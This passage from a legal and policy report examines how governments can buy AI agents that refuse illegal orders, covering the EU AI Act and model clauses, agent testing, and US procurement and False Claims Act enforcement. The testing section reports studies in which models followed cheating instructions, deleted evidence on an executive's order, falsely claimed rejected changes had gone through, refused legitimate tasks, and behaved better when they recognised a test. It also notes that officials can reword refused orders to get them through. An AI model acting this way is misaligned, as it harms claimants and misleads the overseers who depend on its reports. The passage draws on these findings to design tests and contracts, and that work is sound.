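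Incident reporting leaves a similar gap. Serious incidents include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Sorting claims by protest attendance would probably be such a breach, because data protection law restricts the use of information about political opinions. But the vendor may not learn of it unless the city reports it, and the manager who gave the order may be the person responsible for reporting it.

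Human oversight could appear to conflict with a law-following clause. The Act requires that overseers be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, while the earlier illustrative clause does not let anyone override an agent's clear refusal. The two are compatible if "override" means that the official may personally take the action the agent refused. The city should say so in the contract, because a vendor could otherwise argue that the Act prevents it from supplying an agent whose refusals are final.

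Since February 2025, the Act has also banned some practices for both providers and deployers. One is social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or personal traits in ways that lead to unjustified or unrelated disadvantages. These bans do not create a general duty for agents to recognise and refuse illegal instructions. Like the White House memoranda, the Act has an exception for national security, and it also excludes systems used only for military or defence purposes.

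### What the 2026 delay means for buyers

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force that July and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are December 2, 2027, for uses such as deciding benefit claims, and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

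A city that signs a contract in early 2027 therefore cannot count on the vendor to have completed a conformity assessment, and the city's own duty to assess effects on fundamental rights will not have started. The city can still plan for both by requiring the vendor to supply the documentation on delivery and complete the conformity assessment by December 2027. Without these terms, the city may have to negotiate later with a vendor it already depends on.

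In general, the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, however, systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A long contract for a benefits agent should therefore specify who pays to bring the agent into compliance.

### From Amsterdam's clauses to the EU's

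Amsterdam began developing standard terms for buying algorithmic systems in 2018, before the AI Act existed. The city wanted suppliers to disclose how a system worked and the choices and assumptions behind it, and to help officials explain individual decisions to residents. Jeroen Naves, a lawyer at the Dutch firm Pels Rijcken, used this approach to draft clauses for buyers across the EU in *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023).

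The Commission's network of public buyers published a version of the model clauses in September 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the AI Act. The 2025 update consists of a full set of clauses for high-risk AI, a light set for other AI and a commentary, according to the Public Buyers Community's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) carries a disclaimer that it is a working document, not an official position, and that its users take full responsibility.

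The high-risk set of model clauses turns the Act's requirements into contractual promises from the supplier to the buyer. It also still covers some of Amsterdam's concerns that go beyond the provider's duties under the Act.

| Subject of the clauses | What the supplier must do | Closest part of the AI Act | What a law-following duty could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Article 9 | Treat unlawful orders as a risk that the design must address |
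| Data | Use suitable data and look for bias | Article 10 | Include unlawful orders in the test data |
| Documents and instructions | Describe the system and how to use it | Articles 11 and 13 | State how often the agent obeys illegal orders and refuses legal ones |
| Logs | Make the system record events | Article 12 | Record each refusal and who gave the order |
| Human oversight | Let staff understand and stop the system | Article 14 | Send doubtful orders to a legal officer |
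| Accuracy and robustness | Reach the agreed levels | Article 15 | Set a maximum rate of obedience to clearly illegal orders |
| Quality and correction | Run a quality system and fix faults | Articles 17 and 20 | Retrain or restrict an agent that fails to refuse |
| Individual explanations | Help the buyer explain a decision to the person affected | Article 86, which binds deployers | Explain why the agent refused or referred an order |
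| Use of data sets | Respect the agreed rights of each party | No direct match | Nothing |
| Register and audit | Supply information for a public register and allow audits | Article 49, in part | Let an independent auditor run hidden tests |

None of these clauses requires the system to refuse an unlawful instruction. The light version addresses similar topics but imposes fewer requirements. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Model Contractual Clauses for procurement of non-high-risk AI systems* lists duties on transparency, risk management, data governance, human oversight and cybersecurity.

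A refusal duty probably fits best beside the clauses on accuracy and robustness, because buyers already have to agree on measurable levels there. A line in the risk management clause would be easier to negotiate but weaker, since the supplier could claim to have reduced the risk by some other means. The illustrative clause would need little rewriting for a European city. Its list of laws could start with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, the national constitution and national criminal law.

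EU law generally takes priority over conflicting national law, so officials sometimes have to set a national rule aside. An agent that did this on its own could misread a directive and ignore a statute as a result. It should refer the conflict to the legal officer instead.

### How much the model clauses matter

The clauses are voluntary. The Public Buyers Community's *EU model contractual AI clauses* advised organisations using the 2023 version to judge case by case whether each part was sufficient and proportionate, and to adapt it to the purchase. A buyer that adds a refusal duty is therefore using the clauses as intended.

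In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, procurement law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells calls the update "really minor" and says it mostly tightens references to the AI Act. He also finds the commentary unhelpful on how to fit the clauses into the rest of a contract. That is a serious weakness for a city without specialist lawyers, because a promise about how an agent behaves is of little use if the main contract does not say what happens when the vendor breaks it.

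In the earlier *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available*, Sanchez-Graells expected most AI purchases to fall under the light version of the clauses, which leaves the buyer to decide which clauses and standards to use. He also warned that letting providers classify their own systems, as legislators were then considering, would invite them to avoid the stricter rules. The exception for preparatory tasks in the final Act leaves some of that risk. A law-following duty should go in both versions, because an agent that manages a ministry's email may not be high-risk under the Act, yet it could delete evidence on a minister's orders.

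There is little evidence that buyers have adopted the model clauses. The Public Buyers Community's *Procurement of AI* offers them in all EU languages, which makes them easier to use but does not show that anyone has used them. IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, an opinion article from an association of privacy professionals, says they are "rapidly becoming a reliable source of best practice standards" for private contracts. If so, private buyers are already drawing on wording written for public ones. But the article gives no count of contracts to support this claim, and a company that borrows the text may delete any terms its supplier dislikes.

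### What purchasing adds to a law that binds everyone

The AI Act applies to providers that sell in the EU, including those with no public customers, so a purchasing rule does little more to protect private customers on matters the Act already covers. A legislature that wanted every high-risk agent in Europe to refuse clearly illegal orders could amend the Act, which would reach the market far more directly than thousands of separate tenders.

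Purchasing is more useful where the Act does not yet apply or never will. A buyer can require agents to refuse illegal actions now, while the high-risk duties are still a year or more away, and can require the same of agents that will never count as high-risk. If a provider violates the Act, a buyer with a good contract can also withhold payment or end the purchase without waiting for a regulator to investigate or impose a fine.

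A city that wants an AI agent to refuse illegal instructions should publish that requirement from the start. It can then reject an agent for failing to meet the requirement, which is a much stronger position than rejecting a CE-marked agent as unsafe after the bids are in. In a related case, *Medipac* (2007), a Greek hospital rejected surgical stitches because its surgeons doubted their quality, although the stitches carried the CE mark and met the published requirements. The Court held that the hospital could not reject them on public health grounds without using the safeguard procedure in the law on medical devices. The AI Act does limit national restrictions on selling AI, and a vendor might argue that the EU has therefore settled what a safe AI system is and a city may not ask for more. But a city that declines to buy an agent has not stopped anyone else from buying it.

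The harder obstacle is finding people who can write test orders for the AI agent, agree which ones are clearly illegal and judge the results. Most towns, unlike large ministries, cannot do this. Shared wording in the model clauses, with a shared set of tests, would help them more than a new legal power, because the directive already allows them to set the requirement.

### The proposed Public Procurement Act

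The current directives may be replaced before the end of the decade. On September 9, 2026, the Commission proposed replacing three of them with a single regulation, the Public Procurement Act, which would apply directly in every EU country. Cyprus Mail's *EU proposes simpler public tender rules, ‘Buy European’ criteria* (2026) reports that the act would cover all sectors except defence. EU public buyers spend about €2.5 trillion a year, or 15% of the EU's economic output, though only a small part of that can be for AI agents.

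Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation* sets out the main changes. None concerns how an AI agent responds to orders, but some would make a law-following requirement easier to use. Quality would normally have to count for at least 30% of the score, so a cheap agent that obeys everyone would have less of an advantage if the buyer treated refusing unlawful orders as part of quality. A new innovation procedure would let a buyer describe a problem, test the solutions that companies develop and buy one that works, which suits AI agents because buyers cannot judge their behaviour from a product description.

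The proposal might also loosen the required link to the subject matter of the contract. McCann FitzGerald's *Proposed EU Public Procurement Regulation* reads the draft as accepting indirect links as well as direct ones, which would remove remaining doubts about criteria for the supply chain. A buyer could then more confidently set conditions for the developer of an agent sold by a reseller. An indirect link probably would not cover products the vendor sells to other customers, since those are not part of the supply chain for the purchase.

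The power the Commission would get over green purchasing is more significant for anyone who wants a mandatory rule. According to Loyens & Loeff, the Commission could set compulsory environmental requirements for particular categories of product. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act* also describes plans to gather existing rules on "what to buy", such as those on energy efficiency, into the new law. With a similar power over AI agents, the Commission could require all public buyers to insist on law-following agents, instead of leaving the choice to each buyer. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, could add such a power during the negotiations, but they would first have to agree on what a law-following agent is.

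Most of the political attention has gone to another part of the proposal, which would let buyers favour European suppliers. This could affect which agents are available, because many leading models come from American companies. Suppliers from countries that have procurement agreements with the EU would keep their access where those agreements apply, but Legal 500's *EU Public Procurement Is Changing* (2026) warns that coverage would depend on the individual tender. A city might then have to choose between an American agent that reliably refuses illegal instructions and a European one that gets a higher score for its origin.

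Negotiations had barely begun by early December. Legal 500's *Public Procurement Act* (2026) reported on November 26 that the responsible committee in Parliament had not yet appointed its lead negotiator and that technical talks among governments were starting. Ministers debated the proposal on December 3, according to the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)* (2026), and the public can comment until December 24. The institutions aim to finish negotiating by the end of 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Public Procurement Act*. The regulation would apply two years after it enters into force, realistically in 2029 or 2030 according to Legal 500. Until then, a city that wants a law-following agent will have to ask for one under the 2014 directive.

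## Testing AI agents for law-following and enforcing the contract

A law-following clause is of little use unless the buyer can check whether an agent complies and act when it does not. Several research groups have tested how agents respond when an instruction conflicts with a rule. The results vary widely between models, and many models that behave well in one setting fail in another. A buyer should therefore test the agent it is offered instead of relying on the vendor's claims.

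### How agents respond to improper instructions

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) compared how people and language models respond to a request to cheat. They asked 390 people to write instructions for an agent that would report ten die rolls, where higher reported numbers earned the writer more money. They gave the instructions to language models and to 975 human agents, whom they paid to comply. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the instructions from writers who wanted a six reported every time, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%.

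In a second experiment, the agents declared income subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Some of the people writing their instructions wanted them to declare nothing, and the models followed about 60% of those instructions. Across the two experiments, the human agents followed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully.

Newer models have replaced all four, and lying about a die roll for a few cents differs from breaking the law, so these figures do not measure how often today's agents obey illegal orders. The gap between people and machines still matters because the case for law-following agents in government assumes that human staff sometimes refuse improper orders, and many people did so here even though it cost them money.

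The researchers also tried adding warnings. Three of the four models still usually cheated on the dice after a general reminder about honesty. A flat ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked best. That is discouraging for a clause covering all of federal criminal law, because somebody would have to write a separate ban for each offence.

In the toner experiment, Okamoto and colleagues measured how twelve models responded to different wordings of the environmental rule and different fines. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%, and neither benchmark scores nor the developers' descriptions of their training predicted a model's compliance rate. Some models behaved much like henchmen. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, always chose a certified vendor when the prompt simply stated the requirement, but did so only 34% of the time when the prompt added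 that audits were unlikely and the fine was small.

Deadlines had the largest effect on compliance. When the prompt described the regulation neutrally and enforcement as weak, an urgent request reduced every model's compliance to 9% or less. The prompt didn't order the agent to use certified vendors, so some models may have failed because they misunderstood the rule. But adding an instruction to follow all laws regardless of the user's request fully restored compliance in only one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash. Several of the twelve models now have successors.

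In Rivasseau's simulation of a cryptocurrency firm, the chief executive told the agent to delete an injured employee's messages. Across all sixteen models, the agents deleted evidence in 105 of 160 runs. In 85 of those runs, they first reasoned openly about the fraud or the violence, so misunderstanding is a less likely explanation here. Most of these models are out of date.

The most recent results come from Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*. They tested 19 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 41 office tasks in a commercial product that simulates a company's business software. Each task contained something that could lead a model into misconduct. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 40% contained a violation, and even the four best models had violations in 22% to 24% of theirs. Violations included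 leaking confidential data, breaking a stated policy and refusing a legitimate request, so the 40% figure does not measure how often these models obey illegal orders.

The most common violation was a false claim about an action or a record. Typically, the software rejected a change and the model then told a customer or colleague that the change had gone through. An inspector general therefore cannot rely on an agent's account of what it did.

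None of these studies tested how current models respond to a range of clearly illegal orders from government officials, which is what a public buyer most needs to know. An agency would have to run that test itself or commission it.

### Building the test

The test needs separate scores for obeying illegal orders and refusing legal ones. In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) told six agents to copy the landing pages of popular websites, of which 1,626 prohibited automated copying and 269 did not. Given a plain instruction, five of the six agents copied nearly every prohibited page. When the instruction also told the agents to ignore the sites' terms, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to copy 99.7% of the prohibited pages, but also 98.5% of the pages it was free to copy. A score based only on the prohibited pages would miss those unnecessary refusals. These models date from early 2026, and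 copying a page against a site's terms may be only a breach of contract, but the same scoring problem would arise with any law.

Suppose the federal benefits agency wants to test an AI agent before accepting it. The agency's lawyers start with the laws listed in the contract and write situations in which an official might break each one. They include the facts that determine whether the act is legal, such as whether the claimant received the required notice. The agency uses the situations its lawyers agree on to measure how often the agent obeys clearly illegal orders. It can use the disputed ones to test separately whether the agent refers doubtful orders to the legal officer.

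Testers then need to pair each illegal order with a legal one that differs as little as possible. In the legal version, a manager tells the agent to stop payments to everyone on a list because they missed a compulsory annual review, which the benefit statute allows once the agency has sent notice. In the illegal version, the manager gives the same instruction because the people on the list attended a protest. An agent that refuses only the illegal order has responded to the legal difference, while one that refuses both may just be avoiding any order to stop payments.

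Some twins should involve rules that other rules override. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that models refused 75% of requests to help get around unjust or illegitimate rules. The study concerns the moral standing of rules, so its figure does not measure how often refusals are legally wrong. Still, an agent that treats all rules alike might refuse to pay an eligible claimant because an outdated office directive forbids the payment, even though a statute requires it.

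The agency also has to test whether the agent uses illegal means to carry out legal orders. In *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026), agents chose pictures for websites, merchandise and investor presentations from a set of 200, half in the public domain and half under copyright. The researchers matched the two halves for subject and visual quality, so an agent that picked a copyrighted picture had a comparable lawful alternative. The benefits agency could run a similar test by asking its agent to find out whether a claimant has moved, and giving it both a lawful address check and a database that it may search only with a warrant.

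The agency should then vary the pressure on the agent, such as by adding a deadline, a tight budget or a claim that the director has approved an exception. It should test vague goals as well as explicit orders, because an official who would never order an agent to cut off eligible people might readily tell it to reduce spending by 10% before Friday. Köbis and colleagues found that about 75% of people asked for honest reports when they had to spell out the rules a machine would follow in reporting die rolls, but about 15% chose full accuracy when they only had to set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit.

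The agency has to test the product it will actually use, with the same system prompts, tools and permissions. According to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), Anthropic's published constitution for how Claude should behave does not govern the models the company deploys to the Defense Department. An agency may therefore learn little about the government version of a product from good test results on the commercial one.

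To keep the tests from harming real claimants, the agency can use a method from Sadon and colleagues, who placed software between the agent and the simulated business systems. The software let the agent read records but blocked and recorded every attempt to change one, so the testers could judge what each agent had tried to do. The agency's testers also need to look for steps the agent left out. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) notes that a test of the final output cannot detect an omission such as a skipped consent check. Likewise, a denial letter can be flawless even though the agent never sent the notice that should have come first.

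The contract can then set a maximum for each of the two error rates. It should also require the agent to do its job, because an agent that does very little will break few laws. Amazon's Nova Pro was among the four models with the fewest violations in the Era tests but completed only 30 of its 123 runs correctly, compared with 88 for GPT-6 Astra. Legal exam scores are no substitute for these measures, since a model can correctly answer that deleting evidence is a crime and still delete it.

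The same model may respond differently each time, so the agency has to repeat the tests. If an agent makes no mistakes in *n* independent runs, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that an agent obeys fewer than one in 1,000 clearly illegal orders would therefore take about 3,000 runs without a failure, and the result would apply only to orders like those tested.

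When the agency retests the agent after an update, it should use fresh cases and add any incidents that staff or claimants have reported. Reviewers can also search the reasons an agent gives for its decisions. In the toner experiment, the stated reasoning mentioned the regulation in 96% of violations. But the two models with the highest share of silent violations were among the four most compliant, so an agency should not assume that a compliant model is easy to audit.

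### What a 99% pass rate means over a million tasks

Suppose the benefits agent performs a million tasks a year, and 1% of them involve a clearly illegal order. The agency can choose between a standard version and a stricter one. Each wrongful refusal takes 15 minutes of staff time to resolve, at $60 an hour. All the inputs in this example are illustrative.

| | Standard version | Stricter version |
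|---|---|---|
| Clearly illegal orders | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of illegal orders refused | 99% | 99.9% |
| Illegal orders carried out | 100 | 10 |
| Legal tasks | 990,000 | 990,000 |
| Share of legal tasks refused | 2% | 5% |
| Wrongful refusals | 19,800 | 49,500 |
| Staff time to resolve them | 4,950 hours | 12,375 hours |
| Cost of that time | $297,000 | $742,500 |

The standard version passes 99% of the tests on illegal orders but still breaks the law 100 times a year. The stricter version prevents 90 of those violations for an additional $445,500, or $4,950 each. That seems cheap if each violation would illegally cut off someone's income. But the stricter version also refuses to process 29,700 more legitimate payments, and the $4,950 leaves out the harm to people who are paid late as a result.

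A combined accuracy score would be badly misleading here. The standard version handles 98% of tasks correctly, but an agent that never refused anything would score 99%, because 99% of the tasks are legal.

In the example, the standard version refuses 29,700 tasks, and only a third of those refusals are correct. If illegal orders were a tenth as common, fewer than one refusal in twenty would be correct. Officials would get used to treating refusals as errors, and a legal officer with thousands of referrals might start approving them without reading them.

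An official can also keep rewording an illegal order that the agent refuses. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 63% of the time. The software around the agent should therefore alert the inspector general when a user repeatedly rewords a refused order.

### What testing cannot settle

Many legal questions have no agreed answer. The workshop proceedings by O'Keefe and colleagues note that law varies by jurisdiction and that judges' opinions often leave out part of the reasoning behind a decision. If lawyers disagree over whether the agency may buy location records without a warrant, a tester cannot mark either answer wrong. The test can only show whether the agent recognises the doubt and refers the question.

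Test questions that appear online may also end up in the data that developers use to train the next model, which can then pass the test without behaving any better in new situations. Even if the agency doesn't publish its questions, it sends them to the vendor every time it tests an agent that runs on the vendor's servers. The contract should forbid the vendor to keep these questions or train on them, or the agency should run the test on servers that the vendor cannot access.

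Real misconduct may look different from a test. One official could ask the agent to list people who attended a protest, another could have it match the names to benefit claims, and a third could order it to reject those claims for "incomplete documents". Each request looks fairly ordinary, and the agent may not connect them. Some models also behave better when they recognise a test.

Some federal agencies, like small towns, are short of people who can run such tests. In 2025 GSA closed 18F, its group of software specialists who helped other agencies build and buy technology.

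### Who should run the tests

The vendor can test at the lowest cost, knows the model best, and can catch a problem before it releases an update. But it also chooses the scenarios and wants the sale, so an agency should ask for both error rates, the method, the number of runs and the exact version tested. Specific numbers are easier to check, and the vendor faces more legal risk if it knows they are false.

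Government testers can give every bidder the same hidden test cases. GSA's clause already gives the government the right to run automated tests, though it sets no passing score for law-following. But an office that wants an obedient agent can write an easy test. A central team could write harder tests and spare smaller agencies the expense, but it would still answer to the same president as the agencies it served. The team could perhaps be based at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models.

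An outside auditor can be independent of both sides, but not if the vendor chooses and pays it and can switch to another auditor after a bad report. Hernandez Delgado points to a stronger model in financial regulation. A Spanish investment fund cannot operate until the securities regulator has approved it, and she suggests that AI agents could need similar certification before use. One approval could then serve many agencies. But creating such a regulator would take legislation, and a purchasing office cannot wait for that.

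For an agent that can stop payments or open investigations, the best available arrangement is probably for vendors to submit test results with their offers, a central government team to test the leading offers with hidden cases, and an outside auditor to check samples from the log during use. The auditor should report to the inspector general, not to the office that uses the agent. For an agent that designs leaflets, the vendor's own test results may be enough.

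### What the buyer can do after a failure

The simplest remedy is to reject an agent that fails its tests. If the contract allows the agent to obey at most 1% of clearly illegal test orders and it obeys 4%, the agency can refuse delivery until the vendor fixes the agent. After a US agency accepts a product, it can often reject it only in cases such as hidden defects or fraud. The contract should therefore state that passing the first test does not excuse later violations.

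Once the agent is in use, suspension matters most because it stops the harm while the parties argue about the cause. GSA's clause already lets the agency suspend a system at any time. An agency should keep enough staff to process claims by hand during a suspension, or it will hesitate to use this power.

The agency can also withhold payment or reduce the price. These remedies suit measurable failures, such as a rise in the error rate after an update, and the contract can set the reductions in advance. If the vendor still does not correct the fault, the agency can terminate the contract for cause and may recover the extra cost of a replacement. It can usually also terminate for convenience, without proving a breach, but must then pay for work already done.

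Debarment bars a company from new federal contracts, usually for up to three years. Officials can use it after fraud or a serious failure to perform, but only to protect the government from irresponsible suppliers, not to punish them. In the EU, a buyer may exclude a bidder whose serious failures in an earlier public contract led to early termination or damages. Exclusion is a strong threat to a small reseller but a less credible one to the few companies that build the most capable models, because agencies would lose those models too.

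None of these remedies compensates a claimant who lost benefits because of an illegal order.

### False Claims Act liability

The False Claims Act applies when someone knowingly seeks government money with a false or misleading claim. A liable company owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Private individuals can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

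An agent's failure on a test does not by itself make its vendor liable under the False Claims Act. Suppose a vendor honestly reports that its agent obeyed 0.5% of illegal test orders, but the agent obeys illegal orders much more often in use. The vendor may have breached the contract, but it has not lied. If the vendor's own tests had shown 12% and it reported 0.5% to get paid, the government would have initial grounds for a False Claims Act case.

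The false statement must also be material, meaning it could influence the government's decision to pay. The leading case is *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). A teenager in Massachusetts died of a seizure after treatment at a mental health clinic where many staff lacked the required qualifications or supervision. The clinic had billed Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes, using codes for qualified staff. The Supreme Court held that such a bill can be false because of what it leaves out, even if the clinic never expressly claimed to have complied with the rules.

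The Court also called the materiality standard demanding. Labelling a requirement a condition of payment helps show that it is material but does not decide the question. Courts also consider whether the violation affects an essential part of the bargain or is only minor, and how the government has treated similar violations. If the government pays a claim in full while knowing about a violation, that is very strong evidence that the violation was not material.

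An agency could therefore copy OMB's approach in M-26-04 and call its law-following requirement material, but it also has to treat the requirement that way. Refusing delivery and withholding payment when agents fail would support a later case, while years of full payment despite bad test results would probably defeat one.

The Act defines "knowingly" to include actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and it does not require proof of intent to defraud. A vendor that cancels its tests because it expects bad results, then tells the agency it knows of no problems, could be deliberately ignorant. The court examines what the company's people knew about their statement, so it does not have to decide what an AI agent knows or intends.

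In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that knowledge depends on what the defendant actually thought and believed. Suppose a contract uses a phrase like "clearly illegal", and a vendor believed an order was clearly illegal but reported otherwise. Its lawyers cannot disprove its knowledge by later devising a reasonable reading of the phrase that excludes the order.

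The wording of the clause affects how useful the Act is. If a vendor promises only "reasonable efforts" to make an agent refuse, the plaintiff must show that the vendor knew its efforts fell short. A reported error rate or a promise to disclose failed tests gives a court something much more definite to examine.

### When the agency gave the order

These remedies do little when the buyer is also the wrongdoer. If a manager tells the benefits agent to reject protesters' claims and the agent obeys, the contracting officer may never hear about the order, or may work for the people who approved it. The vendor has little reason to report a breach that would expose it to penalties and embarrass its customer.

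*Escobar* makes the False Claims Act weakest when the agency kept paying despite knowing that the agent obeyed illegal orders, because the vendor can then argue that obedience to the law was never material. A plaintiff might reply that the officials who approved the payments did not know about the manager's order, but that reply fails if the agency's leaders and contracting staff were all involved.

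An inspector general is the most obvious alternative enforcer and can examine the agency's records and demand documents from the vendor. But inspectors general can only recommend changes, and the president can remove them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later found that the officials who sued had been dismissed unlawfully but declined to reinstate them. A log that only the inspector general can read is therefore an unreliable safeguard.

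The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, is further from the president's control, and by statute the president cannot dismiss its head. Its auditors could compare the agent's log with the agency's decisions and look for illegal orders that the agent obeyed. They could not cancel the contract, but they could give Congress evidence that did not come from the agency. The clause could require the vendor to keep a copy of the log for these auditors in a form that neither the vendor nor the agency can alter.

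Courts, unlike auditors, can order an agency to stop a practice. A claimant who discovers why the agent rejected her claim could ask a judge to block the practice and restore her benefits. She could not normally sue under the vendor's contract, because courts seldom let members of the public enforce government contracts unless the contract was clearly meant to give them that right. A drafter could grant the right expressly, though vendors would charge for the risk. The larger difficulty is that a claimant who receives a letter about "incomplete documents" has no reason to suspect anything else.

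Losing bidders can challenge a contract award in court or at the Government Accountability Office, and their interest in winning the business makes them good enforcers at that stage. They have much less standing to complain about what the agent does once the contract is running.

Congress can demand documents, question officials and cut off money. It could also adopt the funding condition that O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose and require someone outside the agency to run the test. How hard it uses these powers depends largely on whether the president's party controls Congress. Its committees also have to learn of a problem before they can investigate it.

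Much therefore depends on whistleblowers. Federal law protects many government and contractor employees who report illegal conduct, though less strongly in intelligence work. A vendor's engineer who knows that the company falsified its test results can also sue under the False Claims Act. But the Justice Department can take over the case and ask the court to dismiss it, and since the Supreme Court's decision in *Polansky* (2023), judges will usually agree. A president who benefits from obedient agents could use that power to protect the vendor that supplied them.

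Replacing caseworkers with AI agents also leaves fewer people who could report an illegal order. A reliable log can replace some of the information those caseworkers would have had, but someone still has to read it and decide to report the order.

These weaknesses strengthen the case for an agent that refuses, since its refusal protects claimants before any enforcer gets involved. They also make it more important who chooses and configures the agent. In another experiment, Köbis and colleagues let people choose among agents after seeing how each had reported earlier die rolls, and people preferred the dishonest ones. An agency that wanted to break the law would have the same preference, and it could waive the clause or ask the vendor to switch off the refusals. The contract should forbid the vendor to accept such a request without approval from outside the agency, and require the vendor to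 report the request to the inspector general and the Government Accountability Office.

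## Legal limits on what a US government buyer may require

A US agency has wide freedom to describe the product it wants, including an AI agent that refuses illegal orders. The legal risk grows if the president imposes the requirement on every agency, if it differs from vendors' normal terms, or if it covers products the government is not buying.

### The president's power over purchasing

A single agency can put a law-following requirement in its own solicitation without a presidential order. To impose one across the government, the president would probably rely on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, often called the Procurement Act. Its stated purpose is to give the government an economical and efficient system for buying goods and services. The president may set policies he considers necessary to carry out the Act, as long as they are consistent with it.

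The Regulatory Review's *A Fresh Look at the President's Procurement Power* (2024) notes that administrations of both parties have used this power for policies such as banning discrimination by contractors and requiring paid sick leave. These policies affect the price and quality of government purchases only indirectly, so courts have had to decide how closely a policy must be linked to economy and efficiency.

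The leading case is *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn* (1979), in which labor unions challenged President Carter's programme to fight inflation. In 1978 Carter asked companies to limit wage and price increases. The limits were voluntary, but a company that ignored them could not win government contracts above $5 million. The D.C. Circuit upheld the programme. The majority read "economy" and "efficiency" broadly, to cover the price, quality, suitability and availability of what the government buys, and required only a "sufficiently close nexus" between those aims and the president's policy. The trial judge had worried that agencies would reject a low bidder that broke the limits and pay another company more. The majority accepted that this might happen but reasoned that slower price increases would save the government money over time.

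### How the courts divided

In 2021 President Biden ordered federal contractors to have their staff vaccinated against COVID-19. The Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits ruled against the mandate. The Ninth Circuit upheld it in April 2023 but withdrew that opinion in December, after the mandate had ended. According to Bloomberg Law's *Vax Mandate Orders Muddy President’s Procurement Act Authority* (2023), the administration never had a chance to enforce the mandate.

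Federal appeals courts split again over Biden's order that contractors pay at least $15 an hour. The Ninth Circuit ruled against the order in *State of Nebraska v. Su* (Nelson, 2024), and three months later the Fifth Circuit upheld it in *State of Texas v. Trump* (Ramirez, 2025).

The two judges disagreed about whether the Act's statement of purpose gives the president any power. Nelson held that the president can only carry out the operative provisions, which tell agencies what they must or may do. Some of these provisions themselves mention economy and efficiency, including one on when an agency may replace its furniture instead of moving it. Nelson thought they would be pointless if the president could already order anything that promoted economy. Ramirez answered that Congress let the president carry out the whole subtitle, which includes the statement of purpose.

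Nelson and Ramirez also treated the evidence differently. The Labor Department estimated that the wage order would cost contractors $1.7 billion a year, but it did not quantify the savings from lower turnover and absenteeism. Nelson concluded from this that the order would make purchasing less economical, while Ramirez deferred to the president on the economics.

President Trump revoked the wage order in March 2025, and the Fifth Circuit then vacated Ramirez's opinion because nothing remained to decide (Bloomberg Law, *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Biden $15 Contractor Wage Case as Moot*, 2025). The vacated opinion is not binding, but later judges can still adopt its reasoning. The Supreme Court did not rule on the Act in either dispute, so courts could uphold a new order in one part of the country and strike it down in another.

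### A law-following order under each reading

Under the broad reading of the Procurement Act, a president could probably defend an order that agencies buy only law-following agents. An agent that illegally stops benefit payments is unsuitable for the job and leaves the agency with appeals, back payments and lawsuits. The link to economy and efficiency is also closer than in the cases on vaccine and wage orders, because this order would describe the product rather than concern the contractor's workers.

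Under the narrow reading, the president would need an operative provision. The best candidate lets agencies specify their needs in a solicitation, but the solicitation must allow full and open competition and may include restrictive conditions only as far as those needs require or the law authorises. Nelson held that a uniform national wage failed this test because it ignored local markets and stopped bidders from competing on labour costs.

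A law-following requirement for a benefits agent has a better chance of being upheld. The agency needs an agent that will not unlawfully cut off people's benefits, and vendors can still compete on price, speed and how few lawful tasks their agents wrongly refuse. But an order that applied the same standard to an agent designing leaflets for national parks would look more like the wage order. A presidential order telling agencies to decide where they need law-following agents and to record their reasons would be easier to defend legally.

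Nelson also faulted the Labor Department for not considering alternatives to the $15 wage. An agency writing a rule on law-following AI agents should therefore consider milder options, such as making vendors disclose test results, and explain why they would not be enough.

Under another provision, agencies must choose the most advantageous offer, considering price and the other factors in the solicitation. In Nelson's view, this provision governs the choice between bids, not the terms of the resulting contract. An agency could still use it to give extra points to agents that obey fewer illegal orders.

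Extending the requirement to companies that supply the contractor would be riskier. In *Liberty Mutual v. Friedman* (1981), the Fourth Circuit refused to apply a presidential order on discrimination to an insurer whose connection to government work was selling workers' compensation insurance to federal contractors. A model's developer is much more closely connected to the purchase, because the way it trains the model largely determines how the agent behaves. The government would do well to put evidence of that connection on record before imposing duties on developers.

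Opponents might also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for certain decisions of vast economic and political significance. The Fifth Circuit used it against the vaccine mandate. Ramirez doubted that the doctrine applies when the government acts as a buyer rather than a regulator. The government is acting as a buyer when it sets requirements for the agents it purchases, but that would be much harder to argue if the requirements covered every agent a vendor sells.

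### The preference for commercial products

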